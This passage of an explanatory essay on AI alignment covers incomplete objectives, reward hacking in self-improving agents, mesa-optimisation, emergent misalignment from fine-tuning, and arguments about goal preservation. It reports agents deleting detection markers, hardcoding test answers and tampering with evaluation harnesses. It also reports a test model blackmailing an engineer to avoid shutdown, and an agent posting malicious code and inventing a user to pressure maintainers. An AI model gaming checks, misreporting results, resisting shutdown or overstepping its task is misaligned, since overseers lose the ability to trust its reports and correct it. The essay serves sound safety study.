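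Early success is therefore poor evidence that a measure is good. Owners who checked after the first stage would find that both the score and the true value had risen, as they would with a perfect measure. A net loss also appears late, since the true value doesn't fall below its starting level until the score has made about 80% of its total gain.

### How bad it can get, and when it doesn't

The loss in this example is limited because neither maintainability nor its square root can go below zero. With logarithms instead of square roots, the true value would start at about −0.3, fall to about −6.1 when maintainability reached a thousandth of a unit, and keep falling as maintainability got closer to zero.

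The second theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives the conditions for an unlimited loss. Let $C(s) \leq 0$ mean that the available resources allow state $s$, and let $U(s)$ be its true value. For every level $u$, the set

$$\{\, s : C(s) \leq 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \geq u \,\}$$

must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, if anyone pushes the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable. The other condition is that at least one feature outside the measure can fall low enough. Then, whatever level of true value people name, the AI eventually ends up below it, and this holds for every incomplete measure and every method of optimising it. Without compactness the guarantee fails, because an AI could maximise some incomplete measure while the true value kept returning to an acceptable level.

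The paper's example is a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. No matter which two of these the measure includes, the true value eventually falls below where it started.

The NeurIPS reviewers' summary for *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) mentions a concern about how well the paper's results apply to current real-world settings. One reason for doubt is that the features people care about don't always compete. Code that is easy to maintain is also easier to correct, so an agent that works on the same software for months may keep it tidy even if nobody measures tidiness. The paper's model also assumes that the AI keeps going until its score can't rise any further, whereas a real project might run out of money earlier, when the AI's overall value to people is near its peak.

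A measure can also fail when the features it leaves out don't compete for resources with the ones it includes. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C under continuous human supervision, guided by a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passes the whole suite. But a compiler should also reject invalid programs, and the suite contains only valid ones, so the tests gave Claude no reason to build that feature. *SpecBench* found that the compiler accepts, for instance, a program that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests in *SpecBench* and 83.3% of the hidden ones, and almost the whole gap came from invalid programs that it failed to reject.

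Even a measure that includes the right goal can lead an AI away from it if the measure also rewards a step towards that goal. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent earns a large reward for reaching its final goal but then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Each moment at an intermediate step also earns a twentieth of that reward. If the final goal is worth 100 and the agent can reach it once in 1,000 moments, pursuing it earns an average of 0.1 per moment, while waiting at the intermediate step earns 5, so the agent waits there and never reaches the goal.

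### Limiting the optimisation or updating the measure

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies and a combination of them. The first is to make the AI keep every feature outside the measure at its current level. In the coding example, the agent would have to leave maintainability at 0.9, so it would stop at a true value of 3.00. But this requires a way to protect features that nobody has listed, and there may be very many. Researchers have tried to approximate this remedy by penalising any large change to the world, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that doing so reliably will remain difficult.

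The second remedy is to let people update the measure at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing on its own, because in the worst case an agent could wreck maintainability for a tiny gain in speed before anyone intervened. The only safe choice would then be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the AI is efficient, meaning that it reduces one feature only when that lets it increase another.

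With an efficient AI, people should name the features with the greatest sensitivity at that moment. The sensitivity of feature $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i} \Big/ \frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i}$$

or how much the true value rises for each unit of resources spent on that feature. When the coding agent runs out of spare effort, this is about 0.53 for maintainability and 0.49 for the other two. The owners should then add maintainability to the measure. For small enough changes, a rise in the new score guarantees a rise in true value.

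To do this, people need to see what is happening to every feature, including the ones they aren't measuring, and know which ones matter most. They also have to update the measure before the AI has changed much, and the AI has to let them.

Combining the two remedies gives the best result in theory. At each step, people name only the most sensitive and least sensitive features, and the AI keeps all the others fixed. If returns diminish in the usual way, repeating this leads to the best possible state, which in the coding example is 1 unit of effort for each feature. The combination also depends on the assumptions behind both remedies.

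Some systems already update their measures automatically. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) replaces its evaluators along with its agents, but a new evaluator takes over only after being checked against an external standard. The system can also test new evaluators on papers that an earlier evaluator accepted, so the tests cover AI-written work that the external standard doesn't include.

A better measure doesn't always help, though. *SpecBench* gave its agents extra visible tests that combined several features of the software. For a database, the gap between the visible and hidden scores fell from 35 points to 9. For a C compiler, it grew by 25 points, as the agent struggled to satisfy conflicting demands on the same code.

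### Reward hacking in self-improving systems

Reward hacking means raising the measure without doing what people wanted the measure to reward. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows both real improvement and reward hacking. In each of its main experiments, it created 80 new agents. For each one, it picked an agent from its archive, favoring agents with high scores and few descendants. That agent read the logs of its own test runs, chose a feature to add and edited its own code, while the underlying language model stayed the same. The new version joined the archive if it could still edit code.

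The gains on SWE-bench and Polyglot seem to be mostly real, because they carried over to settings that weren't used to select the agents. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. When Zhang and colleagues ran both agents on a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the improved one scored 59.5%.

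In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop its model from faking tool use, which sometimes happened when the model had a lot of text to read. The model would write out a command to run some tests, followed by an invented report that they had all passed. To detect this, they had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Scores ran from 0 to 2 and depended on both this check and whether the agent used real tools throughout.

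The system created 150 agents. One reduced the fault itself and scored 1.67. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two rounds of changes by removing the code that logged the markers, although it had been instructed not to change them. The model could still invent results, but without the markers the detector could not catch them. A rule that kept only the highest-scoring agent would have kept the one that cheated. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when they didn't hide it.

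In one *SpecBench* run, a coding agent first wrote a real C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later wrote a program that looked up each visible test in a table and printed the stored answer. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the run's search process chose it over the compiler.

Such deliberate tricks were rare in *SpecBench*. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database could join tables and group results in separate tests, but failed when a query needed both. It passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Calling this reward hacking is slightly misleading, since the agent may have been trying to build a working database, but the owners still can't rely on the score.

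*SpecBench* includes an appendix on an earlier experiment by the same team, in which three language models tried to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. The visible score was each program's speed on its own, and the hidden score was how fast a whole AI model trained using that program. In 73.8% of cases, the visible score improved but the hidden one didn't. The gap between the two success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 search steps to 57.8 after 100. This fits the three-feature example, in which most of the honest gains come first.

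The team also had the agent review its own work for signs of cheating whenever its score improved. On the graphics programs, this cut the rate of reward hacking from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a set of algorithm problems, it raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%. An agent's own judgment is therefore an unreliable substitute for a better measure.

Agents that can edit the code around their own evaluation have more ways to cheat. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, looked for such cheating in published records from five systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. One kind of two-line edit they describe replaces the agent's actual accuracy with 100% before saving the result. An AI auditor flagged tampering in most rounds of three systems and in fewer than a third of rounds in the other two. Tampering often persisted in the ancestry of the best agent.

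These rates are less precise than they look, because in a test with planted examples the auditor missed about a quarter of the tampering and wrongly flagged about 6% of the harmless edits. Wang and colleagues also define tampering broadly, counting incomplete records and results with the wrong source as well as false scores. So the audit is good evidence that tampering is common in such systems, but not that most of their reported gains are fake.

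METR's August 2026 investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test scored them.

### Scoring on data the agent can't see

One defence is to select agents by results they never see. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, did this with AIDE², the system whose discovered and original improvers tied. Each research agent works on a task using a visible score, but AIDE² keeps a new version of the agent only if that version does better on hidden data with the same budget. In eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

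Srikanth and colleagues then measured reward hacking on graphics programs, which the system had not used for selection. The original agent cheated or failed to carry over its gains in 55% of 38 cases, and the final agent in 32%. An agent that human engineers had developed over two years did so in 39%. The system's rate fell even though nobody had asked it to reduce reward hacking. One likely reason is that the final agent's instructions include a reminder that hidden data will decide its score, though the researchers can't tell which changes were responsible. With only 38 cases, the difference between the final agent and the human-built one is too small to mean much.

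The system also found and repaired a fault in one task's scoring program, which crashed on every test case whenever a single one failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system could have exploited the fault instead. The repair is encouraging, but the same ability would let an agent break a working evaluation, so someone still has to check whether its changes are repairs.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* notes that hidden data doesn't catch every shortcut either, because some shortcuts work on the hidden data too. For example, Wen and colleagues' agents found the trick of choosing the most common answer to a math problem, which would work just as well on hidden problems from the same source. An agent might even extract the hidden answers by submitting each possible answer in turn and seeing which scores highest.

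### Why proof checkers hold up better

Proofs that a computer can check, such as those in Lean, avoid much of this. Programming tests only sample what a program does, so an agent can pass them by storing the expected answers. A proof has to establish its theorem for every case the theorem covers, so the measure leaves nothing out if people want only a valid proof of that theorem.

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-improving agent built around this idea. The agent can rewrite its methods, instructions and tools, but not the checker. When it masters practice problems, the system replaces them with harder ones. After 15 generations, the best agent solved 45.1% of 244 problems not used in its development, up from 12.7%. The best agent reached 32.0% when the practice problems stayed the same throughout.

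Even a checker that is perfect in theory needs protection, because an agent with access to the computer it runs on may find it easier to change the result than to prove the theorem. Li and colleagues ignore the agent's claims of success and check each proof again in a separate process. They reject commands that would let the agent prove a different, easier theorem, and they reject the words "sorry" and "admit", which mark a gap in an unfinished proof. They also undo any changes to the checker's files.

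People usually want more than validity. They may want a proof they can understand, or a theorem worth proving, and Lean checks neither. Someone also has to translate the original question into Lean, and if the translation is wrong, the agent can prove a statement nobody was interested in.

Checking a proof is also easier than checking a new version of an AI. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that even a checker with the right standard can't be perfect if the behavior of the systems it judges can depend on its verdict. Suppose a candidate runs a copy of the checker on its own code, then behaves badly if the checker accepts it and well if the checker rejects it. Either verdict would be wrong, so no checker that always gives an answer can accept every improvement and nothing else. It can still avoid all the bad changes by rejecting some good ones, much as the Gödel machine rejects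 any rewrite it can't prove useful.

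## Whether the trained system takes on the target as its own goal

Premise 5 is that the resulting system pursues the target. It can be false even when the measure is perfect. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, but a model that has learned to write them may be aiming to please whoever set the problem, or at nothing in particular, rather than at validity. Training adjusts a model according to what it does, so two models that do the same things for different reasons receive the same reward.

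### What training selects and what the system pursues

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) separates a system's purpose, which is what people optimised it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for. A bottle cap has a purpose, because its designer searched through possible shapes for one that keeps water in the bottle, but it has no goal, because it doesn't optimise for anything itself.

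Many neural networks may not search for solutions themselves, but training can also produce one that searches through possible plans and compares them by a standard it has learned. The training algorithm and the network are then both optimisers. The training algorithm follows a base objective, such as a reward that programmers wrote. The network follows its learned standard, which nobody wrote and which happened to produce good results during training. Hubinger and colleagues call this standard a mesa-objective, from the Greek for "below".

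Their example is an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. Two objectives fit its training equally well:

$$O_{\text{base}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if it reaches a door} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad O_{\text{alt}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if it reaches something red} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, an agent that learned $O_{\text{base}}$ goes to a blue door, while one that learned $O_{\text{alt}}$ navigates skilfully to a red object. The second agent's ability to navigate has carried over to the new maze, but its goal was never the one the programmers intended, and more practice in the old mazes couldn't have revealed this.

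A programmer who suspects the problem can add blue doors to the training mazes. This works for differences that somebody thinks of. It works less well against what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, in which a system understands the base objective but scores well on it only as a means to another goal. Such a system would have a reason to pass any test it recognised as a test.

In 2019 this was mostly theory, and Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the conditions under which training produces an inner search were very poorly understood. It is still unclear how well the idea of an inner search fits a language model, which may have something more like habits or a character than a single objective. Most experiments since 2019 test a consequence that doesn't depend on the inner mechanism, by training a model in one kind of situation and observing what it does in a very different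 one.

### One set of examples, two values

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, produced something like the red-door problem in a language model. They trained two copies of a small model on the same conversations, in which an assistant expresses tastes such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Somebody might have these tastes because they value affordable things, because they are fond of American things, or because they just like cream cheese and have no wider values.

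Before the cheese conversations, each copy had trained on a different set of artificial documents. One set attributed the assistant's tastes to a belief in affordability, the other to an attachment to America. After training on identical conversations, the first copy preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect.

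Bayes' theorem gives a rough picture of why this happens. Let $D$ be the training examples and $g_1$ and $g_2$ two values that the model might learn from them:

$$\frac{P(g_1 \mid D)}{P(g_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid g_1)}{P(D \mid g_2)} \times \frac{P(g_1)}{P(g_2)}$$

If both values would lead to the same conversations, the first fraction on the right is 1, so the conversations don't change the odds, which then depend on what the model had learned earlier. Several of the results below follow this pattern, though training doesn't literally calculate these odds. A score alone can't determine a system's goals, but people may be able to influence them in other ways.

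### The argument from evolution

Humans are the usual example of a system whose goals differ from what selected it. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection favoured people who passed on more of their genes.
2. It did so by giving them desires that led to surviving children in the conditions of the time, such as desires for sex and sweet food. It didn't give them a desire to spread their genes.
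3. People became intelligent enough to change their conditions.
4. They now use contraception, which satisfies some of the old desires without producing children.
5. AI training also selects for results, so a sufficiently capable AI may likewise satisfy whatever desires it ended up with and neglect what its makers selected for.

Hubinger and colleagues also use this comparison, citing people's decision not to have children. But they say in a footnote that they don't expect it to hold up under intense scrutiny. They offer it as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that such a mismatch can exist.

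Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, put much more weight on the comparison with evolution. They think someone who knew only what natural selection rewards could hardly have predicted what people would come to want, and that AI developers are in a similar position. Soares also cited human history as evidence for a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields but its good behaviour doesn't.

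Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that evolution differs from AI training in the respects that matter. Evolution shapes a person's brain, which then learns its values over decades from its own rewards and errors, none of which are based on genetic fitness. Pope estimates that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. In AI development, by contrast, the training algorithm directly adjusts the network that will later act.

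Pope also rejects the idea that humans were trained in the ancestral environment and are now deployed in the modern one, because someone who grows up in a city learns in the city. Ancient and modern people are therefore the results of two separate training runs on different data, so we should expect them to differ. To repeat evolution's failure, a developer would have to build a learner whose rewards don't depend on what humans want, give it billions of times more learning than the process that built it, and leave it unsupervised. Pope compares this to a carmaker whose cars explode because it used landmines as hubcaps, and other carmakers would learn nothing about their own cars from the explosions.

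This seems right about the size of the mismatch. The near-total mismatch between human desires and genetic fitness doesn't show that an AI's goals will be equally far from its reward. Evolution still supports the more modest point that selecting for results doesn't guarantee a desire for those results. But we no longer need evolution as evidence for that point, because the cheese experiment demonstrates it in a language model, with the kind of training that Pope thinks is relevant.

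Pope goes too far when he also concludes that there is no reason to mention evolution when forecasting AI. Knowing how one mismatch came about doesn't rule out a different process producing another. His reply also depends on how developers build AI. If an agent learned on the job for months between updates to the underlying model, it would have something like a lifetime of its own, with rewards its developers hadn't checked. There would then be a gap between the two levels, though probably one far smaller than a billionfold.

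He thinks a person's learning within one lifetime is a better comparison. This comparison is less alarming but not entirely comforting. A child whose parents reward sharing may come to care about other children, or may learn to share only when a parent is watching.

### Insecure code and a change of character

Training on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves in general. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on about 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security flaws. When they then asked it about other subjects, it sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for eradicating humanity (recounted in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

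The rate depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it was 20% on eight questions the researchers had picked afterwards for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 they had fixed in advance. A control model fine-tuned on secure code didn't show the effect.

The same effect occurs in subjects other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o generate questions in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. Fine-tuning on either set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on the correct ones didn't. When a model trained on bad car advice was told that a user needed money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi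 scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and a human reviewer is more likely to miss them.

Wang and colleagues also found the effect with reinforcement learning, which is closer to how a self-improving system would train. They rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, more for inaccurate answers than for accurate ones, and it became broadly misaligned. A reward is just a number and carries far less information than a written example, so they suggest that the model already contained something like a bad character, which the reward brought out.

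These experiments reward bad behaviour on purpose. A company that wants a better programmer wouldn't do that, but it might reward bad behaviour by accident if insecure code passes its tests. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment when a quarter of the health advice in the training data was wrong, but with code, three-quarters of the examples had to be bad.

### How common the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, with two training runs for each open model. They gave the models 240 unfinished sentences and scored the models' completions. One sentence was about what the model would do if someone betrayed its trust. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship when it had been trained on secure code, but described tracking the person down with a gun when it had been trained on insecure code.

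A model counted as affected only if its insecure version scored significantly worse than its secure one, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's good behaviour. GPT-4o was affected again. Of the open models, only two very large ones, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were affected in both runs.

The models also tended to learn the task before their character changed. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code by step 8 of 40, when its answers on other subjects were still normal. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the skill. The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of overtraining. That is encouraging for a company with a limited task, but a self-improving process would keep training for as long as the score rose.

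Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on 13 sets of training data, most of which were not about code. For 12 of the sets they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery, and excluded questions on the subject of the training. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate afterwards, the shift is

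$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

so 0 means no change and 1 means that the model now always misbehaves. A model that goes from 20% to 60% has a shift of 0.5.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Average shift | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 (14) | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3 (70) | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3 (8) | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3 (12) | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3 (4) | 0.217 | 0.583 |
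| Qwen3 (32) | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4 (31) | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8 (27) | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The controls hardly shifted, so the wrong answers caused most of the change. But the table shows no clear link with model size, while Schreiber and Goldstein found a fairly strong one. The two results may not conflict. Schreiber and Goldstein mainly trained models on insecure code and saw a consistent effect only above 200 billion parameters, and none of the models in the table is that large. In Domingues and colleagues' own tests, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight original questions, although it increased discrimination.

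Some of these numbers are hard to interpret. Ministral-3 also became less capable, which may account for part of its high score. Qwen3.8's near-zero result could be due to the fine-tuning method, which left much of the model's unusual design unchanged. Deception was already common before fine-tuning, so a shift of 0.4 could mean a rise from 60% to 76%. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination only once.

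*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives further reason for caution, because it reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to small details of the training data. A handful of good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in answer length. With the lengths matched, the models could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned as the training data changed.

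### Why a narrow lesson might spread

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning and found one that became more active in every misaligned model. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the toxic persona feature. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models removed much of the bad behaviour.

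Their explanation is that a model learns many characters, including nasty ones, from the text it is first trained on. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character that would give bad advice, because this is an easy way to predict the answers. It also strengthens that character's other traits. Some of the misaligned reasoning models mentioned such a character in their written reasoning, for instance a "bad boy persona".

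This fits the Bayesian picture, because a nasty character explains the bad advice better than a helpful one does, and it was already available. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) adds some support from a different kind of evidence. It reports that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning partly predicts how badly the model will answer that question afterwards, so the model's earlier state seems to affect where the damage shows up.

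Domingues and colleagues list alternatives to the persona explanation, based on the intentions implied by the data or on properties of the training process. They regard the question as open because each explanation rests on different models and data. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned worsened more, which suggests that the training may weaken good behaviour rather than create a bad character. They caution that the result could also reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

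### When a model learns to cheat

The experiments above feed a model bad answers or reward it for giving them. A self-improving coding agent is more likely to discover bad behaviour on its own, by reward hacking. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it reward hacks on the kind of coding tasks the company uses to train Claude. They told the model about some ways to cheat, either in its instructions or through artificial documents, and then rewarded it for passing tests it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat and also behaved badly on unrelated tests, including by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious users.

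When the instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model kept cheating but behaved much better elsewhere. Researchers call this kind of instruction inoculation prompting. The usual explanation is that cheating teaches a model to be disobedient only if it goes against the model's instructions. In terms of the formula, permission makes a well-behaved assistant about as likely to cheat as a bad one, so the cheating is weaker evidence of which one the model is.

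Outsiders can't easily check a result that depends on Anthropic's own model and tasks. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) therefore repeated the study at the UK's AI Security Institute with four open models. They built programming tasks with three loopholes, one of which lets a program exit before the tests run and still receive full marks. In one version of the experiment, the instructions described the loopholes but told the model not to use them. In another, the model trained on roughly 70,000 documents about the loopholes, and its instructions gave no hints. As a control, they trained models in the same way with the loopholes closed.

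With the instructions, all four models learned to cheat. With only the documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models didn't. The models didn't become misaligned in general, but some became much more likely to do one or two bad things. The worst run that used only the documents was on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, with an average misalignment rate of 12.8% over six tests. It framed a colleague in 65% of the cases on one test, but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of Betley and colleagues' questions. The control for this model had also become slightly more misaligned, which makes the effect of the cheating less certain. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the rates were only about 6%, but the increase over the control was clear.

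The documents alone made two of the models somewhat misaligned, before they had practised any cheating. Anthropic hadn't seen this in its own model. So part of the harm in such experiments may come from reading about cheating.

Golechha and colleagues also tried six versions of the instructions on the smaller Olmo model, ranging from forbidding the cheating to asking for it. The model learned to cheat under all six, soonest when the instructions encouraged it. But misalignment on two of the tests was highest with some of the reframed instructions, so the experiment did not clearly confirm that reframing helps. Schreiber and Goldstein describe another experiment in which reframing cut misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%, but prompts that targeted the suppressed behaviour could bring much of it back.

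*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tests whether reframing works when it comes from documents instead of instructions. Its training material includes about 56,000 documents that describe reward hacking as compatible with good character, such as an invented article on how safety researchers came to embrace it. A model then practises on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so the way to pass is to cheat. The documents didn't prevent misalignment from spreading. As in the cheese experiment, documents can determine which of two harmless values a model takes from an ambiguous example, but they apparently can't always make it treat cheating as innocent.

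Wang and colleagues had found a milder result in 2025. A model that learned to reward hack on real coding tasks showed no broad misalignment on their main test, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. For premise 5, this may be worse than the cartoonishly evil behavior of models trained on bad advice, because a company might take much longer to notice a coding agent that misreported its results than one that recommended robbing banks.

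### Whether good targets spread too

If training on bad code can worsen a model's character, training on good behaviour might improve it just as broadly. Wang and colleagues found some evidence of this. They took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 examples removed nearly all of its misalignment. Correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked almost as well. *An Emergent Mirage* makes the speed of this recovery look less reliable. A model that returns to its earlier behaviour also hasn't necessarily become better than it was before the insecure code.

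*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from attempts to stop Claude from behaving badly as an agent. In the fictional tests, the model has a goal and discovers an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly in an average of 22% of cases across three such tests.

Training the model on about 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving well in similar situations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the researchers changed the answers so that the assistant also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples brought it to about 1%. The assistant's actions were the same with and without the explanations, so the explanations must have made the difference. This again fits the formula, since an assistant might refrain from blackmail for many reasons,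 and an explanation rules some of them out.

Other training examples hardly resembled the tests. In these, a user faces an ethical problem and the assistant only gives advice. A model trained on them did as well on the tests as one trained on a set of near-copies 28 times larger, and it did better on a separate, broader audit of behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier production model, had trained on near-copies and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models did, so its low blackmail rate made it look better behaved than it was.

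Training on stories also worked. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on fiction about AIs that behave admirably. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. In their experiments, such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, the stage at which a company would train for a target skill such as programming.

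Li and colleagues got a similar effect in other companies' models by training them on documents that explained why an AI shouldn't cling to its own survival, and then on ordinary conversations that showed the right behaviour. Bad behaviour in tests like Anthropic's fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone reduced it nearly as much. However, one of the models did about as well without the documents when it was trained on enough conversations that included the assistant's reasoning.

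So good character can spread, and this is probably the strongest support for premise 5. But the lessons that spread were about ethics, and people wrote or commissioned them for that purpose. This doesn't show that a company can train for excellent code and get a trustworthy programmer as a side effect. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the control models trained on good advice behaved about as well as before, but they had little room to improve.

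Golechha and colleagues found that telling one misaligned model it was being evaluated improved its behaviour more than telling it to behave well. They tested only two models and don't put much confidence in the finding. If the result holds more widely, low rates of misbehaviour in tests may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise tests, which is likely to improve as models do.

### Christiano's warning and the case for present methods

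Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he began by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, in which AI systems with goals of their own would be in charge and nobody could stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible.

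One of his main reasons concerns premise 5. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer the lectures are named after, said training gives AI a reason to get high scores rather than to help people. They called learning from human ratings a temporary band-aid. Christiano's example was a Claude agent in a safety test by the AI Security Institute. To complete its task, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the software's maintainers got in its way, it hid what it had done and invented another user to pressure them.

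This agent may well have been pursuing the task it was given, in which case premise 5 was true of it in a narrow sense. It doesn't seem to have had a secret goal unrelated to that task, but it had no concern for the things its instructions left out. The example therefore supports the claim that models learn to value success at a task above honesty, but we can't tell from it whether they would want power for its own sake.

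Pope is much more optimistic about present methods. He expects them to keep working through sudden jumps in ability, including jumps caused by AI doing the research. He compares eight alignment methods, including learning from human ratings, with eleven recent technical advances, and doesn't expect any advance to make any method fail catastrophically. For example, a company that switches to a more efficient training algorithm can still train its model on human ratings. The results from Claude partly support him, because better lessons about ethics carried over to new situations and survived further training.

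But Pope was writing in 2023, and most of his eleven advances make training cheaper or faster. They don't produce a model that understands its task better than the people who rate it. Ratings could stop working once a model does, because raters could no longer tell a good answer from one that only looked good. This could happen even if every earlier technical step had been compatible with ratings.

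In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano also expects that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't give any current approach, on its own, more than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligence under human control. He hopes AI systems will work out a solution during the intelligence explosion. For that to succeed, those systems would have to aim for a real solution, not just one that their graders accept.

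## Whether the target survives repeated self-modification

A system that pursues the target today can lose it when it rewrites its own code or builds a successor. Premise 6 is that this doesn't happen, which is demanding because it must hold for every change in a long series. If each generation had an independent 1% chance of corrupting the target, the target would have a 61% chance of surviving the 49 generations in the earlier example of 10% growth.

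### Why an agent would protect its goal

Omohundro thinks that advanced AI systems will look after their goals themselves. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. An agent chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve its present goal.
2. Changing the goal is one of the available actions, and it affects everything the agent does afterwards.
3. A later version with a different goal would usually do less for the present one.
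4. So the agent rates the change as a bad action and avoids it.

In "The Basic AI Drives", Steve Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books. If a faulty edit or an arsonist's suggestion gave it the goal of burning them, its future self would work against what it now values. He also expects such an agent to make its goals explicit before it changes itself, because its builders may have left them implicit in an algorithm, where a later version could easily alter them by mistake.

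Omohundro allows a few exceptions, in which an agent would change its own goals. An agent that is short of memory might delete a part of its goal that it never expects to use. An agent in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge and show this to its opponent to deter an attack. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds cases of outside pressure. A very poor system might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting somebody's products, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. He considers all of these cases rare, but giving up goals to avoid destruction could become common if people regularly threatened to shut systems down.

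### Three ways to judge a change of goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put the argument into mathematics and found that it works for only one of three kinds of agent. In their model, every action has two parts. The agent does something in the world, and it also picks the utility function that it will use from the next step on. It can always pick the one it already has. The three agents differ in how they score an action:

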